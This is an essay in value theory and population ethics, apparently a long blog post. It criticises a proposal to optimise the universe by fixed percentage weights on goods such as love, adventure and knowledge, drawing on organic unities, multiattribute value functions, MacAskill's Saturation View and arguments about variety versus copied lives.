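Keats complained in his poem *Lamia* that "cold philosophy", roughly natural science, would unweave the rainbow and empty the mines of gnomes. Yudkowsky replies in *Explaining vs. Explaining Away* (2008) that Keats confused explaining something with explaining it away. The rainbow is still there after scientists explained it, whereas the gnomes had never existed and people stopped believing in them.

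On this view, love is still love when it is given a weight of 0.5. The weight could at most take away the belief that nobody would trade any love for anything else, and if Yudkowsky is right about how people behave, that belief was never true.

The distinction concerns physical facts, and it carries over to values only in part. An account of the rainbow can leave things out without harming the rainbow, because the rainbow does not depend on the account. But the weights proposal would use its account of love as a blueprint, so anything the account left out would be missing from the universe built from it. The argument therefore shows that describing what one loves in numbers is harmless, but not that filling the universe from that description is.

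Another difference is that raindrops bend light the same way whatever anyone believes about optics, whereas how two people think of their friendship is part of the friendship. If a man visits a friend in hospital and mentions that, by his calculations, the visit scored 0.2 higher than a sailing trip, the friend might well feel hurt even if the calculation is correct.

Yudkowsky explains this kind of reaction by what a price signals. People who refuse to put a price on something show that others can rely on them, and anyone who quotes a price sounds as if he plans to defect. In the sailing example, the friend has learned how little better the sailing would have had to be to win out. If a stranger had worked out the same figure and kept it in a notebook, the friendship would have been unchanged. This explanation seems right, and it answers one objection to the weights proposal, provided that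 the planner does the arithmetic and the inhabitants simply love each other. That answer would not cover a world where everyone had to consult the weights before visiting a friend.

### Life inside a tile

The remaining defence is to consider the pattern from the point of view of someone living in it, rather than from a distance, where we see it repeated across a galaxy. The pattern might include a woman who falls in love, crosses an ocean and learns to prove theorems. She would be puzzled to hear her life called a tile, since she never meets her copies.

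The philosopher David Pearce, in an essay that Qualia Computing excerpts, considers why the prospect of turning matter into pure bliss "leaves almost everyone cold". He suggests that one reason is that people expect the bliss to be intense but don't expect to still be themselves. They are more attracted to a future of what he calls gradients of bliss, in which people keep most of their memories and values, and even the low points could be better than anything we can feel now. Pearce questions this reaction by pointing out that people also lose their sense of self during orgasm, yet rarely complain that it lasts too long.

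If the loss of self fully explained the coldness, it should disappear once there are people in the tiles. But the 50/30/20 world can be full of people, and many who hear about it still feel that something is missing. Some of them may be picturing themselves as the raw material. That would be a reason to leave existing people alone, as Pearce does in his own compromise, where he imagines converting everything except an island of minds living on gradients of bliss. He expects little resistance, because most people probably wouldn't mind if somebody converted a rock on the far side of the moon.

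That is only Pearce's guess, and it wouldn't show much even if it were correct. A person can be indifferent to the loss of one tree and still care about the forest. Someone who shrugs at the blissful rock also needn't think it makes the universe better. Pearce himself thinks the idea can motivate only a rare kind of "hyper-systematiser" who likes its simplicity. He also thinks uniform reward is incompatible with intelligence, since an intelligent mind has to respond differently to good and bad news. The woman in the tile could not cross an ocean or find a mistake in a proof if everything felt equally wonderful, so she must feel less good at least some of the time.

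Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* is about what would be left to do once technology had solved every problem. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, Bostrom urges readers not to reject engineered bliss by reflex. The idea disgusts people because the closest things they know, such as drugs and pornography, are tawdry. A good version might be walking through the woods at sunrise while feeling the joy of a first child's birth and Einstein's excitement when he first glimpsed relativity, then feeling a different blend in the afternoon. Engineers could also supply a sense of meaning.

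A suspicion of cheating remains, and Bostrom has suggestions for people with increasingly strict standards. They could study great art, or climb Everest on foot even though a machine could take them to the summit. They could drink tea, which may be no less valuable on their 200th birthday than on their 100th. He thinks even a life with no further progress need not be monotonous, and compares it to a kaleidoscope, where a fixed set of rules keeps producing new patterns.

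Alexander is less sure about the sports. He wonders whether weightlifting would still be a sport if a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would lift. The adventures in a tile raise a similar doubt. If the planner has selected one pattern and copied it, the planner already knows how the voyage ends. The sailor doesn't, and her uncertainty and fear are real, which may be enough to make the voyage an adventure. Our own voyages also have fixed endings if the laws of physics are deterministic. Alexander's favourite idea in the book is a passing reference to zones where utopia has been suspended and a climber who falls really dies.

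He also admits that he might not be able to write a story set in such a utopia in which people's lives look happy and meaningful from outside. This gives some support to the view from inside, because an observer's failure to imagine that a life is meaningful is no evidence that it is empty.

We have no reason, then, to pity the woman in the tile. But her life would be the same whether the next galaxy contained a different civilisation, a copy of her own or nothing at all. She would describe it the same way in each case, so her description can't help us decide which of those universes is best. Similarly, if a library held only copies of one excellent novel, readers who each borrowed a copy without looking at the other shelves might all be delighted, but their delight wouldn't show that the library had a good collection.

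The defence also depends on every tile containing a whole life, which the weights do not guarantee. They apply to totals for the universe, which a planner could reach with some people who only love, others who only explore and others who only study.

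## Goods whose value depends on one another

A universe filled with love, adventure and learning in proportion to their weights might contain couples who never leave home, explorers with nobody to come back to and scholars who do nothing but read. The weighted sum gives it the same score as a universe with equal totals in which every life has some of all three goods. Many people would find the second universe much better, because they think a voyage is worth more to someone whose family misses her. If they are right, scoring love and adventure separately leaves out the extra value they have together.

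### Wholes and parts

The simplest way to value a whole is to add up the values of its parts. For example, Heathwood (2013) points out in *Organic Unities* that the simplest view of how good a life is adds up how good its days are. Moore warned against assuming that values add up this way in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he held that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts".

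His example is the consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness doesn't seem to be worth much by itself either, since some awareness is worth very little. Yet being aware of something beautiful is very valuable, so its value can't be the sum of the values of the object and the awareness.

Moore called such a whole "organic", and philosophers now call them *organic unities*. He meant only that the value of the whole differs from the sum of its parts' values. The parts needn't sustain each other, as organs in a body do. Brown's *The Significance of Value Additivity* (2020) gives everyday examples, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish.

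Adventure, one of the goods on Frankena's list, is an easy example. A sailor who makes bold decisions in a storm has nothing at stake if she knows her ship cannot sink. Her adventure lacks danger, which hardly anyone would list as a good; Frankena's list includes security instead. A planner would presumably give danger a weight of zero or less, remove it wherever that saved resources, and record as much adventure as before. Moore thought it at least possible that adding a bad thing to a good whole could make the whole better, and danger at sea seems to be such a case.

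Achievement depends on difficulty in a similar way. Someone who copies a crossword's solution from the back page ends up with the same grid as someone who worked it out, but has not achieved anything. Difficulty has no value of its own, since nobody wants jar lids to be harder to open.

Suppose a man falls in love by letter with a woman whom a prankster has invented. His feelings may be as strong and tender as if she existed. A planner who measures love by how the lover feels will count his love in full, and inventing a woman takes fewer resources than creating a real one.

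Several recent theories of what makes a life go well have this structure. Hurka's *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (2019) discusses versions by Derek Parfit, Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan. On these theories, the good for a person is a whole that combines something like pleasure and knowledge, and neither is good for them alone. A planner who produced the pleasure in one galaxy and the knowledge in another would produce nothing good for anybody.

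Philosophers disagree about whether goods change in value when they are combined. Suppose love alone is worth 3, adventure alone is worth 2, and a life with both is worth 9. On Moore's view, love is still worth 3 and adventure 2, and the combination adds 4. Hurka's earlier paper, *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998), contrasts this with a view that Christine Korsgaard has defended, on which the goods can change in value. Love might rise to 5 and adventure to 4, and the combination would add nothing. Hurka shows that the two views can always give the same total, so a planner who needs only totals doesn't have to choose between them.

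If Moore is right, a weight for love could correctly state love's own value, though not the value of a whole that includes it. If a part's value instead changes with context, love has no single correct weight. Dancy argues in *Are there organic unities?* (2003), from the link between values and reasons, that even intrinsic value varies with context. Brown defends Moore's side in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), partly by appealing to a link between values and reasons that Dancy accepts.

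### When separate scores are enough

Decision theorists have worked out exactly when the values of separate goods can be added. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state the result, citing Gerard Debreu's 1960 work and a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Suppose someone can rank every combination of three or more goods, consistently and without sudden jumps. Her ranking fits an additive formula if and only if the goods are *mutually preferentially independent*. This means that whichever goods we hold fixed, her ranking of combinations of the others doesn't depend on the levels of the fixed goods.

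Suppose a woman has to choose between two voyages. On the first, her companion tells her the truth and little happens. On the second, he lies to her about his past and the trip is thrilling. If her values are given fixed weights and added up, the amount of honesty she would give up for more adventure can't depend on how much love there is.

| Her companion | First voyage | Second voyage | She prefers |
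|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger (no love) | Much honesty, little adventure | Little honesty, much adventure | The second |
| Her husband (much love) | Much honesty, little adventure | Little honesty, much adventure | The first |

Both preferences make sense, since a stranger's tall stories do her no harm but her husband's lies would spoil the trip. Yet no additive formula fits both rows. Within each row, both voyages have the same amount of love, so love adds the same number to each side and cancels out. The extra adventure would then have to be worth more than the lost honesty in the first row and less in the second.

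She might always want more honesty, other things being equal, and still have these preferences. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) draws this distinction for ordinary purchases. It is natural to assume that a buyer prefers higher quality whatever the other features are, but it is a much stronger assumption that her trade-offs between some features never depend on the rest.

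If people's preferences pass the test, their values can be written as V = f(L) + g(A) + h(K), where f, g and h can be curves, so the first hour of love may add far more than the thousandth. The formula V = 0.5L + 0.3A + 0.2K also requires all three to be straight lines. Smith and Dyer mention a study for the US Air Force that scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes. The project teams had to agree whether each attribute's curve was straight, bent or S-shaped before any curve received a weight.

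Analysts often write such a formula with weights that total 100%. They scale each curve to run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, so each weight measures how much it matters to go from worst to best. The weights therefore depend on the range of levels each good can take. Suppose V = 10√L + A + K, and each good can run from 0 to 100. Each good then adds 100 points from worst to best, so each has a weight of one third. If each good could reach 10,000, love would add 1,000 points and the other two would add 10,000 each. Love's weight would fall below 5%, although nobody's preferences had changed.

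The test also lets through some preferences that few people would call additive. If value is a product of the amounts, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking of any two worlds. (This breaks down at zero, which has no logarithm.)

A choice between two coin tosses can show whether someone thinks goods are worth more together. The first toss gives a world with both love and adventure or a world with neither. The second gives a world with only love or a world with only adventure. Each good has a 50% chance of existing either way, so someone who simply adds up the utility of each good must be indifferent. Anyone who prefers the first toss thinks the goods are worth more together. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) has a similar example in which having both health and wealth is worth more than the sum of their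 separate values.

A survey could easily miss this dependence. In Smith and Dyer's example, a woman values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a term for consumption. An analyst asks her what quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, and she answers 0.6. If the analyst asks about length and consumption in the same way and adds up the scores, some of the rankings will be wrong. With equal weights on quality and length, for instance, the sum would rank two years at perfect quality above fifteen years at quality 0.5, whereas her formula ranks them the other way round.

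An additive formula can reproduce her rankings only if the halfway point is about 0.45. To find that point, she would have to work out how many years she would give up for each improvement in quality. So if we ask people separately how good love is and how good adventure is, their answers may look like numbers to add, even though those people would multiply them.

### Judging one good at a time

Moral philosophers often compare two cases that differ in only one factor and infer how much that factor matters in every case. Kagan (1988) objected to such arguments in *The additive fallacy*. Brown reports that Kagan thought they rely on the unstated assumption that value is additive.

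The best-known example comes from James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin. Another sets out to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and stands by while he dies. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't make one kind of euthanasia worse than another either. But that difference might still matter when comparing two doctors, even if it doesn't matter when comparing these two men.

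Someone choosing weights could easily make the same mistake. If we imagine two worlds that are alike except that one has more adventure, we learn at most what adventure adds to a world with that much love, honesty and danger. The warning also applies to changing one step of the weights proposal at a time to find which one causes the bad feeling. A finite list is harmless when a city council scores housing plans, and maximising may be too, but that doesn't show they are harmless together when the planner has the whole universe to fill.

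### Five factors at 0.7

Goods might depend on one another so strongly that a single failure ruins the rest. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse present Forethought's toy model of this, which multiplies the factors together, in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). In this model, a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could one with a wide variety of happy engineered drones.

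If five factors are 0.7 each, their average is 0.7 but their product is only about 0.17. A single very low factor can reduce the product even more. In their example, five factors are between 0.87 and 0.99 and a sixth is 0.03, so the average is 0.78 but the product is 0.021. They compare this to a life that is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and say such a life may be closer to the median life than to the best ones.

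The comparison is persuasive, but the figure of 0.17 depends on the exponents as well as the decision to multiply. Each factor in the toy model has an exponent of 1. If the exponents were weights that added up to 1, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula, each of the five would be 0.2 and the same future would score 0.7. The future with one factor at 0.03 would score about 0.53. The score also depends on the number of factors. With ten factors at 0.7 and exponents of 1, the product is below 0.03, so someone who describes the same future in finer detail may give it a much lower score.

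Both choices of exponent give the same ranking of futures that have the same factors, but they disagree about gambles. MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to define amounts of value, with extinction at zero, so a score of 0.17 means that a future is as good as a 17% chance of a perfect one and an 83% chance of extinction. Anyone who accepts the toy model therefore has to think that a 20% chance of perfection and an 80% chance of extinction is better than a future certain to score 0.7 on everything. That is hard to believe, but one can reject it and still think that the happy clones are missing something important.

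### Adding the missing terms

A defender of formulas can reply that the original one was too simple. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, says that he likes riding his bike and listening to music, but dislikes doing both at once. He infers that he also cares about being able to focus, which he had left off the list. Kant supposedly thought that happiness is good in virtuous people and bad in vicious ones, and Schwarz would handle this by adding another value, that people get what they deserve. If nothing else worked, he would treat the complete state of the world as a single item and give it one score.

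One commenter notes that the mathematics behind this also requires intermediate cases. If the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people, the possible values might form two "islands" with a gap between them. Schwarz agrees that this requirement could go unmet but suspects it isn't a serious problem.

Brown reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that almost any view about the value of wholes is compatible with adding the values of their parts, provided the parts don't overlap, so that nothing counts twice. He thinks additivity matters only when some of the parts could exist on their own, as a pedal can exist without a bicycle. The weights proposal meets this condition because the planner may produce love in one place and adventure in another, so whether their values add up makes a practical difference.

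*Multiattribute Auctions* describes a more modest fix called generalized additive independence. It gives a joint score to each group of goods whose values depend on one another, then adds the group scores. For example, love and honesty could share one score, and knowledge could have its own.

Suppose we add one such term to the weighted sum:

V = 0.5L + 0.3A + 0.2K + 0.4LA

With ten units of each good, the three original terms contribute 10 and the new one contributes 40. So 80% of the value comes from having love and adventure together, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them. If the planner again has 100 units of resource, and a unit of love takes 2 while a unit of adventure or knowledge takes 1, the best plan spends about 50 on love, 50 on adventure and nothing on knowledge. Swapping the weights of love and adventure moves less than one unit of resource, so the percentages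 now have almost no effect on the plan.

The new term is also flawed because L and A are totals for the universe, so it gives full credit even if the love all belongs to couples who stay at home and the adventure to explorers with nobody to return to. We could multiply love by adventure within each life and then add up the lives. But dividing the same resources equally among ten people would cut this term to a tenth, so the planner would do best to give everything to one enormous life. Curves that flatten out could fix that, but we would then have to check for other problems. Frankena's eighteen entries form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three. Most of them probably don't need a term of their own, but we can't tell from the percentages which ones do.

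Dependence between goods is a good reason to give up on a list of percentages, though the defender is right that it is no reason to give up on utility functions. The best way to try to keep the list is to use the weights as exponents in a product, where they still set each good's share of the budget. But a product can't represent the preferences of the woman choosing between voyages. If she has even a little love for the stranger, the product must rank the two voyages the same way in both rows, and if she has none, it makes both voyages with him worthless.

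## Whether repeating the same good adds value

Suppose the planner designs one excellent life in which love, adventure, knowledge and honesty support one another, then copies it until the matter runs out. Objections about how goods combine don't apply here, because every copy contains the whole combination. Anyone who still feels that something is missing must be objecting to the copying.

MacAskill calls this the *monoculture problem* in Forethought's *The Saturation View*, an April 2026 draft that came out of his work with Christian Tarsney. He thinks academic philosophers have mostly overlooked the problem.

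### Two worlds and a short proof

MacAskill compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two are alike. They differ in their bodies, personalities, interests and accomplishments, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives through the same events.

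MacAskill thinks Variety is better. But almost all prominent theories accept two principles that together imply the opposite:

- *Pareto*: if two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for somebody and worse for nobody, then that world is better.
- *Anonymity*: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

The proof works with any number of people, so three will do.

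| World | Lives | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Sculptor, sailor, botanist | 100, 95, 90 |
| Variety* | Sculptor, sailor, botanist | 100, 100, 100 |
| Homogeneity | Sculptor, sculptor, sculptor | 100, 100, 100 |

To get Variety*, we raise the sailor and the botanist to 100 without changing the kinds of lives they lead. Two people gain and nobody loses, so Variety* is better than Variety by Pareto. Variety* and Homogeneity each have three people at 100, so they are equally good by Anonymity. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

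The proof doesn't add up people's welfare, so switching to a theory that averages welfare or gives priority to the worst off doesn't avoid its conclusion. Anyone who prefers Variety has to reject one of the principles. Anonymity is the obvious one to reject, because it implies that replacing a sailor and a botanist with two more sculptors makes no difference. MacAskill replaces it with a weaker principle, on which two worlds are equally good if they match in both the levels of welfare and the kinds of lives. He also limits Pareto to cases where each person's kind of life stays the same. He compares this to valuing the natural environment for its own sake, which can lead someone to think a change is bad overall even though it makes every person slightly better off.

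A commenter on Forethought's newsletter doubts that the copies would be as well off as the original. Suppose the sculptor is happily married to the botanist. In Homogeneity everyone is a copy of her, so her husband doesn't exist. Each copy is either mistaken about her whole marriage or married to another copy of herself. If welfare depends on more than how life feels, each copy has lost a great deal.

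A planner could avoid false relationships by copying whole communities. One reader of MacAskill's replies to critics, which followed the Forethought draft in May 2026, makes this point and adds that repeating an improved Earth is not obviously worse than a more varied universe. The problem of false relationships is therefore a reason to make the tile bigger, but it leaves open whether a second tile is worth as much as the first.

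### Reasons to think copies add less

In his first argument, MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of falling in love, or of creative insight, so wonderful that we would give up years of ordinary happy life for it. Another moment takes the same resources but is very slightly better, so a maximiser produces that one almost endlessly and the first never happens. MacAskill feels this as a tremendous loss. He connects it with the principle of plenitude, which he traces to Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz. According to this principle, a perfectly good and powerful God would create many worthwhile forms of life and not just the best one.

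He also argues from what we want within a single life. Someone who could live for a very long time would probably prefer a wide range of wonderful experiences to one perfect experience repeated, even if they would never get bored. If variety makes a life better, it might make a world better too. Philosophers including C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare proposed judging an outcome by imagining that you had to live through every life in it. Anyone who applied that test to Homogeneity would have to imagine living the sculptor's life trillions of times.

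Another argument draws an analogy with art and achievement, where Michelangelo's *David* seems to be worth more than any of its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole more than the thousandth. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the person who makes a replica hasn't designed the statue, and later travellers know that people can get to the Pole. The copies in Homogeneity have no such advantage. Each sculptor there is like someone who carves an identical *David* without ever having heard of Michelangelo, and so achieves as much as he did.

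MacAskill's last argument is that valuing variety helps with other problems in population ethics. The best known is Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. If we simply add up welfare, any population of wonderful lives is worse than a large enough population of lives barely worth living. A theory on which near-copies add less and less value can avoid this, as the model below shows.

Sceptics have two simpler explanations of why people prefer Variety. Variety is useful because it helps people explore and learn. It is also a hedge for anyone unsure what is good, since a mixed future is more likely to contain some of it. MacAskill accepts both points but says Homogeneity still seems worse to him after allowing for them.

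That reports an intuition that survived but adds no new argument. In a forum discussion of his replies to critics of the Forethought draft, one commenter objects that the sense of loss about the wonderful moment could itself come from the usefulness of new experiences. The example is stronger against the hedging explanation, because it stipulates that the other moment is better, which leaves nothing to hedge against.

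### Lighting a map

The Saturation View is MacAskill's attempt to turn the preference for variety into a formula. It can apply to whole lives, but he prefers to apply it to single experiences. Each experience has a *type*, meaning its qualitative character, such as whether it is joy or awe, sight or touch, simple or complex. A type doesn't include how good the experience is. The types form a map on which similar types lie close together.

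An experience adds *intensity* to its own place on the map and to places nearby, in proportion to its welfare. A function converts the intensity at each place into *illumination*. Each further unit of intensity adds less illumination, and the illumination there never reaches its ceiling. The value of a world is the total illumination from good experiences minus the total from bad ones. MacAskill compares the map to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each experience sends current to the lights around its own colour, and the brighter those lights already are, the less the current brightens them.

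He illustrates this with a model of only nine types in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells hold experiences clearly better or worse than nothing, and the centre holds near-neutral ones. An outer experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A near-neutral experience affects only the centre. The function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5, and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

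Suppose everyone has the same kind of experience, whose cell is in the middle of the top row. Its welfare reaches six cells. If the total welfare is W, each cell gets W/6, and the world is worth

6 × (W/6)/(W/6 + 1) = 6W/(W + 6).

The total is 3 with 6 units of welfare, 5.4 with 54, and 5.94 with 594. More copies always add value, but they can never bring the total to 6, because the bottom row stays dark. A kind of experience in a corner lights only four cells, so its total can never reach 4. Barely good experiences light only the centre, so no number of them is worth as much as 1, and the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow. A world with all eight outer kinds can get as close to 9 as we like.

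The ceiling matters as much as the diminishing returns. Another commenter on Forethought's newsletter asks why MacAskill doesn't use a logarithm, which also rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. With a logarithm, enough copies of one life could still outdo any particular varied world, though the planner would need far more of them. The commenter thinks one more happy person should always make a universe better, and a ceiling is compatible with that. But a ceiling also implies that all the further copies together may be worth very little, which is much harder to accept.

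### Three goods on the map

In the nine-cell model, a planner hardly needs any variety to do well. One kind of experience in the middle of the top row and another in the middle of the bottom row already reach all nine cells. This is how different worlds score when they divide the same total welfare equally among the kinds they contain:

| Total welfare | One kind, on an edge | Two kinds, on opposite edges | All eight outer kinds |
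|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.98 |
| 36 | 5.14 | 7.07 | 7.05 |
| 360 | 5.90 | 8.76 | 8.75 |

Two kinds score slightly better than eight, because dividing the welfare among all eight leaves the corners a little dimmer. The 50/30/20 world scores 7.05 if love is on the top edge, adventure on the bottom and knowledge on the left, and they supply 36 units of welfare in those proportions. That equals the score for all eight kinds to two decimal places. So the model gives a reason against filling the universe with one pattern, but almost none against a mosaic of three.

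MacAskill warns that the nine-cell model is unrealistic in this respect. In the full view, each experience reaches only a tiny region of the map, and he thinks a world close to the ceiling would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Suppose one kind of experience can realize at most a trillionth of the map's total value. Three kinds can then realize at most three trillionths, however often the planner repeats them, so a mosaic of three patterns is nearly as bad as a monoculture.

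But "love" on Frankena's list covers many patterns, including a first romance at sixteen, a marriage of fifty years and a father's feelings for his newborn son, and each of these takes countless forms. A planner could use love's whole share on different kinds of love without repeating any of them. The percentages allow this variety but don't require it, and the weighted sum favours repeating whichever form of love takes the fewest resources.

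Even a planner who never repeated a romance might do badly on this view. In his May replies, Forethought's MacAskill imagines a future full of joyful and very diverse lives, all of them human or inspired by humans. If such lives occupy only a small part of the map, that future achieves only a small fraction of the possible value, because it lacks alien-like forms of life and the kinds of minds that AI might make possible. The planner's mistake would then be listing only what humans value. Someone who wanted variety because they pictured many kinds of people might be surprised that this view also calls for non-human lives.

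### Does a twin count for less?

One reader has an identical twin whose life has been very similar to his, and asks on Forethought's newsletter whether this gives him less moral worth. A commenter in the forum discussion says that when someone offers him a good experience, he doesn't check whether anybody else has already had it. If he learned that a clone had enjoyed the same thing last week, he would still insist that his own experience was good.

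MacAskill answers that copies keep nearly all their value at first. The toy function makes repetition look much worse than he intends. In a single cell, the first unit of intensity adds 0.50 and the second adds only 0.17. He prefers a function such as x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), which is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when it is halfway to its ceiling. On his view, two blissful clones are much better than one, and the twins lose practically nothing. His view is also about how much a life adds to the value of the world, so the commenter's experience could still have been as good for him as it felt.

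This reply covers ordinary cases, but it doesn't remove the implication that once enough near-copies exist, a large benefit to one more person can count for almost nothing. In the nine-cell model, suppose one kind of bliss on the top edge has brought its six cells to an intensity of 999 each. Unlimited further bliss of that kind can add at most 0.006, while a new kind of pleasure on the bottom edge, with a welfare of only 0.06, adds about 0.03. A commenter on the newsletter gives a similar example, in which one person's first taste of a sweet outweighs perfect bliss for infinitely many people.

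Suffering poses an even harder problem. If its badness saturates in the same way, one more person in agony makes the world hardly any worse once enough people have suffered like that. MacAskill admits that adding an enormous amount of suffering, together with one barely good life, would then sometimes be better than doing nothing. If the badness of suffering has no limit, a tiny chance of vast suffering can outweigh a near-certain utopia. In Forethought's draft, he calls his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. He adds that any theory that limits badness and tells us to maximise expected value will have similar trouble.

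Several readers raise the possibility that the universe is infinite. Every kind of experience might then already exist infinitely many times and contribute all the value it can, so nothing anybody did could make the universe better. MacAskill's draft includes a possible fix that uses infinitesimals, so that one more good experience always adds an infinitely small amount of value. Kindness would then still be better than cruelty in such a universe, but only by an infinitely small margin.

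### No one is better off

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that Homogeneity is obviously better. To get from Homogeneity to Variety, we have to make a particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better. If that person complained, we could only point to the increased variety, from which "absolutely no one benefits". He quotes Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that the question about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

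MacAskill replies that preferring Variety was always a judgement about the pattern of value in the world. If we rule out such judgements, we also have to deny that art, knowledge or nature has any value beyond what it does for people. This reply is fair, because Thornley's objection relies on Pareto, and someone who prefers Variety has already decided that Pareto has exceptions.

Variety is still unusual as a value, because nobody gains from it. Many people think inequality is bad even between strangers on two planets that will never make contact, so they already accept that a pattern can matter when nobody notices it. But giving the worse-off planet more would benefit someone there. In Variety, by contrast, the sailor would have been happier as a sculptor, and nobody else gains from her being a sailor.

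In his other reply, MacAskill returns to the choice within one life. If I choose a varied life over endlessly repeating my best moment, most of my days fall short of that moment. It would be odd for me-on-Tuesday to complain, since the choice made my life as a whole richer. He suggests that if the boundaries between people don't matter morally, Thornley's harmed person is in the same position as me-on-Tuesday.

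The forum commenter who wouldn't check for clones tests this by imagining that he forgets each experience before choosing the next, since copies don't remember one another's lives. He says he would then choose the amazing experience every time over a slightly less amazing one. Not everybody will agree. A woman whose doctor told her that she had lived the same perfect Tuesday for thirty years, forgetting it each night, would probably be appalled. However, much of what she has missed is development. Her children never grew up, and she never finished learning the cello. Every copied life can include that kind of development, so her case supports variety within each life much more than variety between lives.

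Our liking for variety may also be a habit that misleads us here. Another newsletter commenter imagines copying a life with friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art in it, all at the highest level. The thought of a universe full of such copies offends him, but he distrusts the reaction, because in ordinary experience repeated things tend to be thin and this life isn't. What the copies would leave out is lopsided lives, such as that of a painter who lives like a monk and paints one kind of picture. If leaving her out is a serious loss, then very fine differences between lives matter, and he worries that we would just be collecting permutations. (This is the problem of deciding when two goods count as the same.)

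### Boredom

Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" that an endless human life would become meaningless. His example is Elena Makropulos, an opera character who has been 42 for some 300 years. She is bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened.

Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), explains how Williams generalises from her. We have some desires, such as wanting a good meal, only on the assumption that we will be alive. Others, such as wanting to finish a book or fight for justice, give us a reason to go on living. An endless life is worth wanting only if it is mine and it helps satisfy the desires that give me a reason to live. Williams thinks these two requirements eventually conflict. If my deepest desires stay the same, they will sooner or later stop motivating me. If new ones replace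 them, the person who has them is no longer me.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures can be repeated forever. According to the summary in Against Professional Philosophy (2020), he thinks the repetitions must be suitably spaced. A person who heard the same quartet every hour would soon hate it, but she might enjoy hearing it once a decade forever. If that is right, repetition alone doesn't stop an experience from being pleasant, even within one life.

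We can't learn much about copies from either argument. Williams's character is bored because she remembers, and Fischer's spacing works because appetite recovers between occasions. In a universe of copied lives, each woman falls in love for the first time, as far as she can tell, so the experience is no duller for her. Someone who imagines being bored by the trillionth copy is imagining an observer who has watched all the others.

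Mitchell-Yellin's own reply to Williams is more useful. He argues that getting what we want normally ends a desire but doesn't end valuing. A man who wants a watch stops wanting it once he has it, but he can go on valuing it for decades by looking after it and minding when it gets scratched. Mitchell-Yellin also notes that promoting something we value needn't mean trying to bring about more of it. For example, a woman who values her friend wants him to flourish without wanting there to be two of him.

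A maximiser treats valuing love as wanting as much love as possible. If valuing love is more like caring for the love that exists, a person can value it deeply and see no reason to make a trillionth copy of a love affair, even though nothing is wrong with the copy. She would also have no reason to make a trillionth *different* love affair, so this view would explain indifference to a universe full of copies, but not a preference for Variety.

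### A planet nobody will see

Eric Schwitzgebel defends variety without relying on anyone's enjoyment of it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), he imagines a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect, and asks what we would hope for there. He expects us to prefer life to bare rock, and to prefer reefs, forests and foxes (or their alien equivalents) to microbes alone. He also expects us to hope for beings who make art, tell jokes and wonder about the stars, and who disagree with one another in their opinions and values.

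He denies that this is just a preference for a beautiful planet. Beauty matters because a spectator, real or imagined, would appreciate it, but he thinks diversity has value regardless of how any spectator would react. He admits that he has only described this view vividly, not argued for it, and hopes that readers already agree.

Most of his questions don't isolate variety. Foxes can feel things that microbes can't, and beings who tell jokes have goods in their lives that foxes lack. Even in the question about opinions, the people live together, so their disagreements give them something to talk about. A cleaner test would add a second planet, equally remote and out of contact with the first. If the first planet already has everything he hopes for, should we want the second to be an exact copy, or equally good but entirely different? Many people would choose the different one. But this preference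 might be much weaker than their preference for foxes over microbes, and they might give it up if the copy were even slightly better for those who lived there.

### Variety as a way of finding things out

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees with MacAskill that varied lives are better than copies, but argues that he misunderstands why. The institute holds that variety matters because it is how people discover what is worth wanting. Wilhelm von Humboldt thought people need a variety of situations to develop. John Stuart Mill drew on him in arguing for "experiments in living", since nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit whom. Karl Popper added that if human knowledge grows, we can't predict today what we will learn tomorrow.

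By this standard, the Saturation View repeats the mistake of the theories it is meant to replace. A theorist still draws a map of all possible experiences and works out the best future from it before the people who could correct the map have lived. MacAskill says that by default we can treat the map's features "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want" (an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better). The same complaint applies to a planner with a list of percentages, and replacing the percentages with a map of a trillion kinds of love would not answer it.

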